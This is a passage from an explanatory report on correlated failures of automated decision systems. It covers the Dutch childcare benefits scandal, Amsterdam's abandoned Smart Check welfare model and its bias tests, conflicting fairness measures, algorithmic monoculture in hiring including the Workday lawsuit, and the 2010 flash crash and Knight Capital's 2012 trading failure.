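The harsh rules made the harm severe, and the model helped to concentrate it on poor, single and foreign parents. If the authority had chosen 26,000 applications by lottery instead, its reviewers would still have demanded full repayment for trivial mistakes, but only about 1,000 of the reviews would have concerned people without Dutch nationality, rather than about 5,000. If it had kept the model but corrected errors in proportion to their size, being selected would mostly have meant a late payment and some paperwork. The model's use of nationality would have been discriminatory even under lenient rules.

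A reviewer looking at a single file could not see that foreigners were five times as common among the selected files as among recipients. Seeing this required a count across all the files, which the authority did not do until an advisory committee asked in November 2019, the month the authority stopped using the model.

### Who answered for it

The regulator received a tip about the tax authority's use of nationality in April 2017. When it asked, the authority replied in July that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits division did not admit until April 2019 that this was wrong or at least incomplete. As in Australia, an outside watchdog lost time because it relied on the agency's answers. The National Ombudsman had already concluded in 2017 that the authority's treatment of parents was disproportionately harsh.

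In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the whole cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. Amnesty International reported that 42,000 parents had come forward by mid-2021 and 19,000 of them had received money. It criticized the scheme for offering no redress for discrimination itself.

There were two separate fines. In one, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined the minister of finance €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data. €1 million of this was for using nationality as an indicator in the risk model. The rest was for storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens and for using nationality in searches for organised fraud. False statements made during the regulator's investigation counted against the minister.

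The larger fine, a record €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 and was for the blacklist, not the model. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists six violations, including that the tax authority had no legal basis for the list and that the information on it was often false. The list had 270,000 people on it, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Taxpayers bore the cost of both fines because they were imposed on a ministry.

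### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam had its own reasons to want a better system. Its welfare investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, yet they find nothing wrong in more than half of the new applications they investigate. Like Leiden, the city had also used a crude "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, which was meant to produce fewer investigations and find more real errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

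Smart Check would replace the caseworker who decides which applications go to an investigator. It was trained on the results of 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

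The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. Reviewers at the tax authority had not had this information. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes several layers of human oversight for Smart Check. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide. The city trained these employees not to trust the model too much.

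It also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, among other things. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard of the plan in the autumn of 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city went ahead despite this objection, which bias testing could not resolve because it applied even to a perfectly unbiased model.

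Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a study of benefit recipients found that even a right of appeal would only slightly increase their trust in such systems and would not overcome their basic opposition.

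### What the tests and the pilot found

The figures here come mainly from Lighthouse Reports' methodology. Its journalists wrote their own tests, which the city ran on the real data. Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so they had to trust the totals the city gave them. The city could not reproduce all its earlier results exactly, but the differences did not change the main findings.

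The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The model didn't use nationality, but presumably used other features linked to nationality.

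The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased too, but against different groups, wrongly selecting women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This made the model less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with errors. In testing, the difference in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

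In the summer of 2023, Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to the investigators than before, and these investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

More than half of the past investigations in the training data had found something worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on this sample predicts far too many errors, which explains the excess flags. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed that problem, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

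Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, also a relative gap of 22%, it would happen about one time in 200. The strength of the evidence therefore depends a good deal on how many wrong flags there were. The model had also completely replaced the caseworkers, so the city had no group to compare it with.

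In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam had to choose what "fair" meant before it could test for it. It decided to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. There were other reasonable choices, and Lighthouse Reports shows that they disagree about the city's original model:

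| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but to Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

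The reason is that the two groups had different rates of applications worth investigating. The table implies that the rate was about 47% among Dutch applicants and 60% among the others. A simpler example shows why such a difference causes trouble. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 100 faulty applications in group A and 200 in group B, and three possible models:

| Model | Group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Faulty applications caught | Correct applications flagged | Flags that are wrong |
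|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | B | 160 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | A | 80 | 40 | 80% | 4.4% | 33% |
| 2 | B | 160 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| 3 | A | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 33% |
| 3 | B | 80 | 40 | 40% | 5% | 33% |

Model 1 gives everyone with a correct application the same 10% chance of a needless investigation, but its flags are much less reliable for group A. Model 2 makes the flags equally reliable for both groups, but an innocent person in group B is then more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A. Model 3 equalises both measures, but only by missing 60% of the faulty applications in group B while catching nearly all of those in group A.

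This holds generally. Let b be the share of a group's applications that are faulty, c the share of those that the model catches, and w the share of its flags that are wrong. For each applicant in the group there are bc right flags on average, and for every right flag there are w/(1−w) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of correct applications, 1−b, gives the chance that a correct application gets flagged:

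Chance = [b/(1−b)] × c × [w/(1−w)]

If b differs between two groups, then c, w and this chance cannot all be the same for both, unless the model makes no wrong flags or catches nothing. A bad enough model can improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. But in Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed the gap in wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants while widening the gap in how reliable the flags were. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not tested for.

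All these measures also depend on past judgments being correct. The city admitted that deciding what was "worth investigating" involved subjective judgment. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with foreigners, the 60% would partly reflect their prejudice, and no calculation based on the same data could reveal it.

### Did the ethics procedures fail?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thinks the city used every tool the field recommends and still went on with "fundamentally a bad idea". The record supports him on several points. The expert bodies that the city consulted approved Smart Check, a model that turned out to be biased and no better than caseworkers. The Participation Council objected but could not stop it, and the elected city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The Algorithm Register still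 lists fairness and accuracy as advantages of Smart Check. That entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city abandoned the model because it was neither fair nor accurate.

But the procedures arguably worked. The city set out to learn whether the model was fair and effective, found that it was neither, and stopped within months, whereas the tax authority's model ran for more than six years. A trial costing about half a million euros was a reasonable risk given the expected savings.

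The second view is right about the pilot but gives too much credit to the earlier assessments and approvals, which did not reveal the problem. The city found it by comparing the model's flags with investigators' findings, first on past applications and then on live ones. An organisation that could afford only part of Amsterdam's programme would do best to keep this comparison.

Someone still has to act on the results. De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Groot Wassink refused, and later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The childcare benefits scandal was still recent, and without it the team might have got the extra year.

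After abandoning the model, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

The main argument for caution about models is that Amsterdam could not rely on its correction for bias. The correction worked on old data but failed on new applicants, and if the city had skipped the pilot, it would have applied the retrained model to everyone. A weaker argument for holding models to a stricter standard than caseworkers is that a single model repeats its bias in every case, while the prejudices of many caseworkers partly cancel out. In Amsterdam they evidently did not cancel out entirely, since the caseworkers as a group were biased in the same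 direction. The city could also change the model's bias by retraining it, whereas nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

### What Dutch officials and researchers now think

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam who had supported Smart Check, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited algorithms for ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, provided it does not use characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using AI for such decisions.

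In 2026 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published advice based on a report by Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's magazine Cursor, she explains that fairness tests can measure a difference between groups but can't establish whether there is a good reason for it, which people to compare, or how it affects those who lose out. She is also sceptical of corrections that force a model to meet a numerical target, because there are countless ways to meet it, many of which have little to do with the target's purpose. Amsterdam's reweighting is arguably an example.

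Her conclusions may affect enforcement, because the institute is one of the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act. Tim Peute, a policy adviser there, says regulators should look beyond bias figures when they judge the risk of discrimination. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations, including government bodies and universities, have also agreed on a non-binding guideline for profiling algorithms.

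Weerts thinks fraud detection with algorithms should be possible in some cases if done properly. But she doubts it is worth the money, given the experts and upkeep it needs, and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud. The tax authority's experience lends some support to prevention. It told the regulator that nationality had stopped predicting errors partly because clearer public information and a better application form had reduced incorrect claims.

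## Hiring algorithms shared by many employers

The Australian and Dutch welfare agencies each ran their own system, so in each country the decisions that failed together came from one organisation. Employers choose their hiring software separately, but many buy it from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies and more than 60 of the hundred largest US companies used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

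Critics of this algorithmic monoculture mainly worry that employers as a group will hire weaker candidates, and that some people will face systemic rejection, in which every employer they apply to turns them down.

### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

If an algorithm judges candidates more accurately than a firm's own staff, it seems obvious that firms should all use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can be a mistake even if the algorithm never breaks down. Their model works as follows:

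1. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Any given candidate would be worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows how much.
2. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is available to both. Both methods make random errors, though the algorithm makes fewer.
3. Human evaluators at different firms make independent errors. Firms that use the algorithm get exactly the same ranking.
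4. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose that there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to a firm. A human evaluator puts the best one first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The table gives a firm's average result under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. (Each such pair makes a ranking 2 times less likely for the humans and 2.15 times less likely for the algorithm.)

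| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 124.1 | 123.0 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.2 | 123.3 |

A firm gets a better result with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 123.3, less than the 124.1 each would get if both kept their human evaluators. When one firm already uses the algorithm and its rival adopts it, the rival's result rises by only 0.3 and the first firm's falls by 3.9.

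Whichever firm hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second must take the next candidate on a list whose errors have already influenced the first hire. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

In the paper's own three-candidate example, the firms lose about 4%, but the percentage looks larger because the candidates' values are drawn from a range centred on zero. In the table, the loss is less than 1%. If each firm also paid a wage of 100, the loss would be more than 3% of what remained after wages.

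The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example above, both firms gain from sharing it if it ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. Below about 59.3%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better to keep its human evaluator, so the trap exists only in the narrow range between those two figures. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under another standard model, Plackett-Luce, each place in the ranking amounts to a fresh draw from the remaining candidates, and sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better to copy its rival's ranking than to use an independent one of equal accuracy.

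They left open how large the loss can get. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible total for all firms is at most twice the total they get when each firm acts in its own interest. (It was Jon Kleinberg who co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The bound holds for any number of firms and ranking methods. It assumes that no candidate has negative value, and that every method is more likely than not to rank the better of any two candidates higher, wherever the other candidates are ranked.

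The proof compares the selfish outcome with the best one and considers two possibilities:

- At least half the value of the best outcome lies in candidates whom other firms hire earlier in the selfish outcome. Those candidates still have jobs, so the selfish total is at least half the best one.
- More than half of it lies in candidates who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Firms could then get that value by switching to the method they use in the best outcome. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

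Kleinberg and colleagues call this answer "rather reassuring", though the guarantee still allows employers to lose up to half, which is a large loss. The guarantee is weaker if the hiring method is biased. If a method can be up to twice as likely to rank the worse candidate above the better one as the reverse, the bound rises from 2 to 5. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The bound also covers only employers' gains, not the effects on applicants.

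### Four million applications to one vendor

For applicants there is real evidence. Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants through online games, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the research. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The process was roughly this:

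1. Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as altruism, willingness to take risks and processing speed.
2. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 current employees in the role apart from random people in its database.
3. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, based on how they had played.
4. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation, and the others did not.
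5. The employer decided whom to interview and hire.

The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The study treats these as rejections, because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications and staff could not have read them all. It has no data on what employers did next.

Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so an applicant could unknowingly get the same score twice, but few people applied to two companies that used the same model. Repeated rejections probably came more often from different models using the same record of how a person played the games. Pymetrics kept that record for 330 days, so one poor session could count against an applicant throughout that time.

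Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected a random 41.8% of its applicants, only about one in 6,000 people who applied to ten positions would have been rejected from all of them. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's own rejection rate. Systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applied to, was more common than expected under this baseline for every number of applications.

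But some of the excess would exist without any monoculture, since unrelated employers may all reject the same weak applicant. To address this, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, which left few weak ones for employers to agree on. The pymetrics study did not separately measure how good its applicants were, so it cannot establish how much of the 4% was due to the shared vendor.

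The researchers also asked whether rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its other models, and got results for 939 people on 495 models. Every person received recommendations from at least 52 models.

Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, a more realistic version limited people to positions that shared an applicant with those they had actually applied for. They then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Even 25 applications would give them only a good chance of being considered by at least one employer.

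### Racial disparities that vanish in the total

As a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring, US regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold.

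The total can hide disparities within individual positions. Suppose two positions each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants. One accepts 40 Black and 60 White applicants, and the other accepts 60 Black and 40 White applicants. Together they accept half of each group, a ratio of 1, but each position has a ratio of 0.67 on its own, so applicants for either job face a serious disparity.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found a disparity against Black applicants that met the standard in 10.6% of positions with enough data. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have got through. Only 0.5% of positions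 had such a disparity against White applicants, so positions with small gaps presumably did more than opposite disparities to reduce the gap in the combined data.

These figures account for the failures expected by chance when so many positions are tested. They may still be too low, because about 60% of applicants had no race on record and the researchers excluded positions with too little data. Failing the test does not make a position's screening illegal, since an employer may be able to show that it needs the selection method.

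The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before use. An outside study that it funded inspected seven models and found a constraint for this purpose in all of them. As in Amsterdam, a correction made during training did not guarantee fair results with new applicants.

All this evidence comes from a single vendor and is based on games rather than CVs. The data end in 2022, before employers could use today's language models to read applications.

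### Would using different vendors help?

Even if employers buy models from different companies, those models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

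Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the best model from each vendor may therefore get less variety than the number of vendors suggests. Banks with similar trading models have a similar problem.

In a hiring simulation, 20 language models rated 60 real CVs. Suppose 20 firms advertise the same job and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If they all use the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each firm ranks applicants at random, only 0.3% get none. When each firm in the simulation used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

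Switching vendors therefore helps a lot, but the decisions are still far from independent. Some of the remaining agreement is probably justified, because some CVs were a poor fit for the job. The simulation used models from 2024 or earlier. Models have become much more accurate since, and if the pattern has held, their mistakes are now more alike.

### Does monoculture shut more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the most thorough defence of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, though Raghavan was also one of the first to model its dangers. They argue that sharing an algorithm does not increase the number of people without work, because that depends on the number of jobs. If 90 firms have one vacancy each and there are 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

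When employers share an algorithm, rejection by one does not mean rejection by all. The candidate ranked second on the shared list loses the first job but gets the next one. With separate algorithms, if each firm has a different favourite, a candidate could come second on every list and never be hired. For three candidates and two firms, Hedden and Raghavan count all the possible rankings and find that any given candidate gets no job in a third of them, with or without a shared algorithm.

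Successful applicants may even gain when employers share an algorithm. When Kim and colleagues limited each simulated firm to one hire, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

This seems to conflict with the pymetrics results because the two papers count different things. Hedden and Raghavan hold the number of jobs fixed, whereas pymetrics had a fixed pass mark and recommended everyone above it. With a pass mark, spreading the same number of rejections more evenly does give more people a chance to be considered. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but think being considered is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

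They are probably right about unemployment as a whole. It is harder to tell whether the same people lose every time, which matters because long periods without work make it harder to find any. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so different people would miss out each year. The pymetrics models could not respond in this way for 330 days, because the company reused a person's game results for that long. A shared algorithm is therefore most worrying when it relies on something that applicants cannot change or do not know about.

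Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Many separate algorithms can together identify good candidates whom a single algorithm of similar quality would miss. If nobody hires those candidates, nobody learns that the algorithm was wrong about them. Hedden and Raghavan propose an ensemble, a shared algorithm that averages the judgments of many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. But an ensemble is expensive because all its parts have to be built, and the simulations assumed that the parts made independent errors. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that an ensemble of language models would gain less.

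The paper also argues that monoculture has a practical advantage, because discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in ninety. This advantage depends on somebody checking the algorithm for discrimination.

### What New York's bias audits look for

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was an early attempt to make employers check their hiring tools for bias. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit does not cover how many other employers use the same tool, or whether they all reject the same people.

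The city allows a vendor to give the auditor data from several employers at once but, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, the official example appears to merge all the data into one total. An audit of pymetrics done that way would have reported the harmless-looking ratio of 0.90. An auditor would have to separate the positions and follow each applicant from one employer to the next to find what the researchers found.

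Enforcement has also been weak. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they deter little if the city doesn't find violations. In December 2025, a New York State Comptroller audit identified at least 17 potential violations where the city had found one.

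Better enforcement of discrimination law would not help people whom every employer rejects for a reason unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic, because the law gives them no claim. No agency collects the data that would reveal this pattern. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to obtain such data from vendors, and they want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily.

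### Can applicants sue the vendor?

An applicant who suspects discrimination would normally sue the employer. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 makes that easier, and Mills describes it as barring employers from using AI as a defence. But an applicant rejected by a hundred employers would have to sue each one. Derek Mobley instead sued Workday, whose recruitment platform was used by all the employers that had rejected him.

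Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. US law can hold an employer liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the harm is unintended. Workday would not have been his employer, so his case depends on the argument that employers handed part of their hiring to Workday's software, making Workday their agent and subject to the same rules.

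An earlier ruling found this theory plausible enough for the case to continue. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Mobley had alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and did not merely apply employers' criteria. The order, dated 16 May, allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim.

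Workday objected that it does not recommend candidates, that employers use its tools in different ways and that the applicants had little in common. The court answered that whether the system puts older people at a disadvantage is a single question with the same answer for every applicant. Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The court did not accept this as a reason for not notifying them, since the size of the group reflected how widespread the alleged discrimination was. Workday's filings put the number of applications rejected using its software at 1.1 billion, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

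More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs have asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

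Some of Workday's arguments cast doubt on whether this is a monoculture. The plaintiffs challenge three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Among the employers described in the plaintiffs' statements, 112 had enabled at least one of the features and nearly 500 had not. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but that does not mean they all use the same algorithm.

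These are one side's claims, and the comparison is weak evidence because most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing. The plaintiffs' evidence has a serious gap. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software had caused the rejections. Bommasani and colleagues could measure racial disparities only because many applicants had stated their race and a vendor had volunteered its records.

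The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. If the judge breaks up the group, its members would have to sue one by one, much as Robodebt's victims had to win their appeals separately. If she keeps it together, one trial could settle the age claim for all of them. The case will be about four years old by the time of the hearing, and no court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates.

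## Financial markets and banks that depend on the same AI models and suppliers

Financial supervisors have looked for shared exposures since the 2008 crisis, and exchanges have been able to halt runaway trading for even longer. By contrast, no agency tracks how many employers use the same hiring software. If any existing framework copes well with correlated failure, it should be the one for finance. Two American failures of automated trading, in 2010 and 2012, show what its safeguards can do, although neither involved anything like today's AI.

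### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within half an hour. The country's two market regulators are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staffs reconstructed the afternoon in a joint final report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts an automated programme to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They are worth about $4.1 billion, and the company wants to hedge shares it owns.
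- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, have absorbed much of the early selling. Now they start selling too, and the E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** These traders pass the same contracts back and forth. They trade more than 27,000 but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price drops another 1.7%.
- **2:45:28.** An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and then starts to rise.
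- **2:45 to 3:00.** The trouble moves to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell have systems that pause after sudden price moves, so buyers vanish. Some shares change hands for a cent, others for $100,000.
- **About 3:00.** Most prices are back to normal.

The selling algorithm worked as designed. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that it aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. After a minute in which 10,000 contracts traded, it would try to sell 900. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though there were no new buyers. The sale reached 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to reach that number.

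In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that the crash had "no one culprit", since bad news from Europe had made investors nervous all day. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much difference his orders made is disputed.

The pauses in individual shares are the clearest case of correlated failure. Each firm had a sensible control that stopped its computers from trading when prices looked wrong. But the controls reacted to the same signal, so the buyers left the market all at once. A regulator who inspected any one of these firms would probably have approved its control.

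The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. They did not cancel sales of shares at half their value.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

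Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

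- **From 27 July.** Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of eight servers, and nobody checks the work.
- **8:01 a.m. on 1 August.** An internal system starts sending emails that mention the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 of them before the market opens, but these messages are not designed as alerts, and nobody acts on them.
- **9:30.** The market opens. Seven servers work correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg, which no longer knows when an order is complete and keeps sending more.
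- **Soon after the opening.** Senior staff see a large position building up, in an account that mixes trades from several sources. They can't quickly tell where it is coming from.
- **During the search for the cause.** Staff remove the new code from the seven servers that work. The old code is still on them, so they begin to fail in the same way.
- **About 45 minutes after the start.** Knight stops the orders. From 212 customer orders it has made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

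Knight made about 1,500 trades a second. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, then lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router or displayed on the monitoring screen.

The attempted repair is a small example of how a shared component can spread a fault. Only one of the eight servers was faulty at first, but staff spread the fault to the other seven by treating the new code as the problem.

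Knight was already subject to a rule that should have prevented this. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset limit. The chief executive had to certify each year that these controls complied. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router went wrong. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and nobody noticed that this was not the certification the rule required.

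Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule. Responsibility was still unusually clear, because the firm that made the mistake also bore most of the cost. But Knight's orders made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

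### What the safeguards can and cannot catch

The rule in force in 2010 halted the whole market only if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, and the index fell just over 9%. US regulators have since added limits for individual shares. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 now stops the whole market for 15 minutes, as it did on four days in March 2020.

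These circuit breakers help if someone uses the pause to notice that prices are wrong and decides to buy, which seems to have happened during the five-second pause in 2010. But halts can also make pricing harder. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of the shares inside it were not trading. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, also cite research that prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely.

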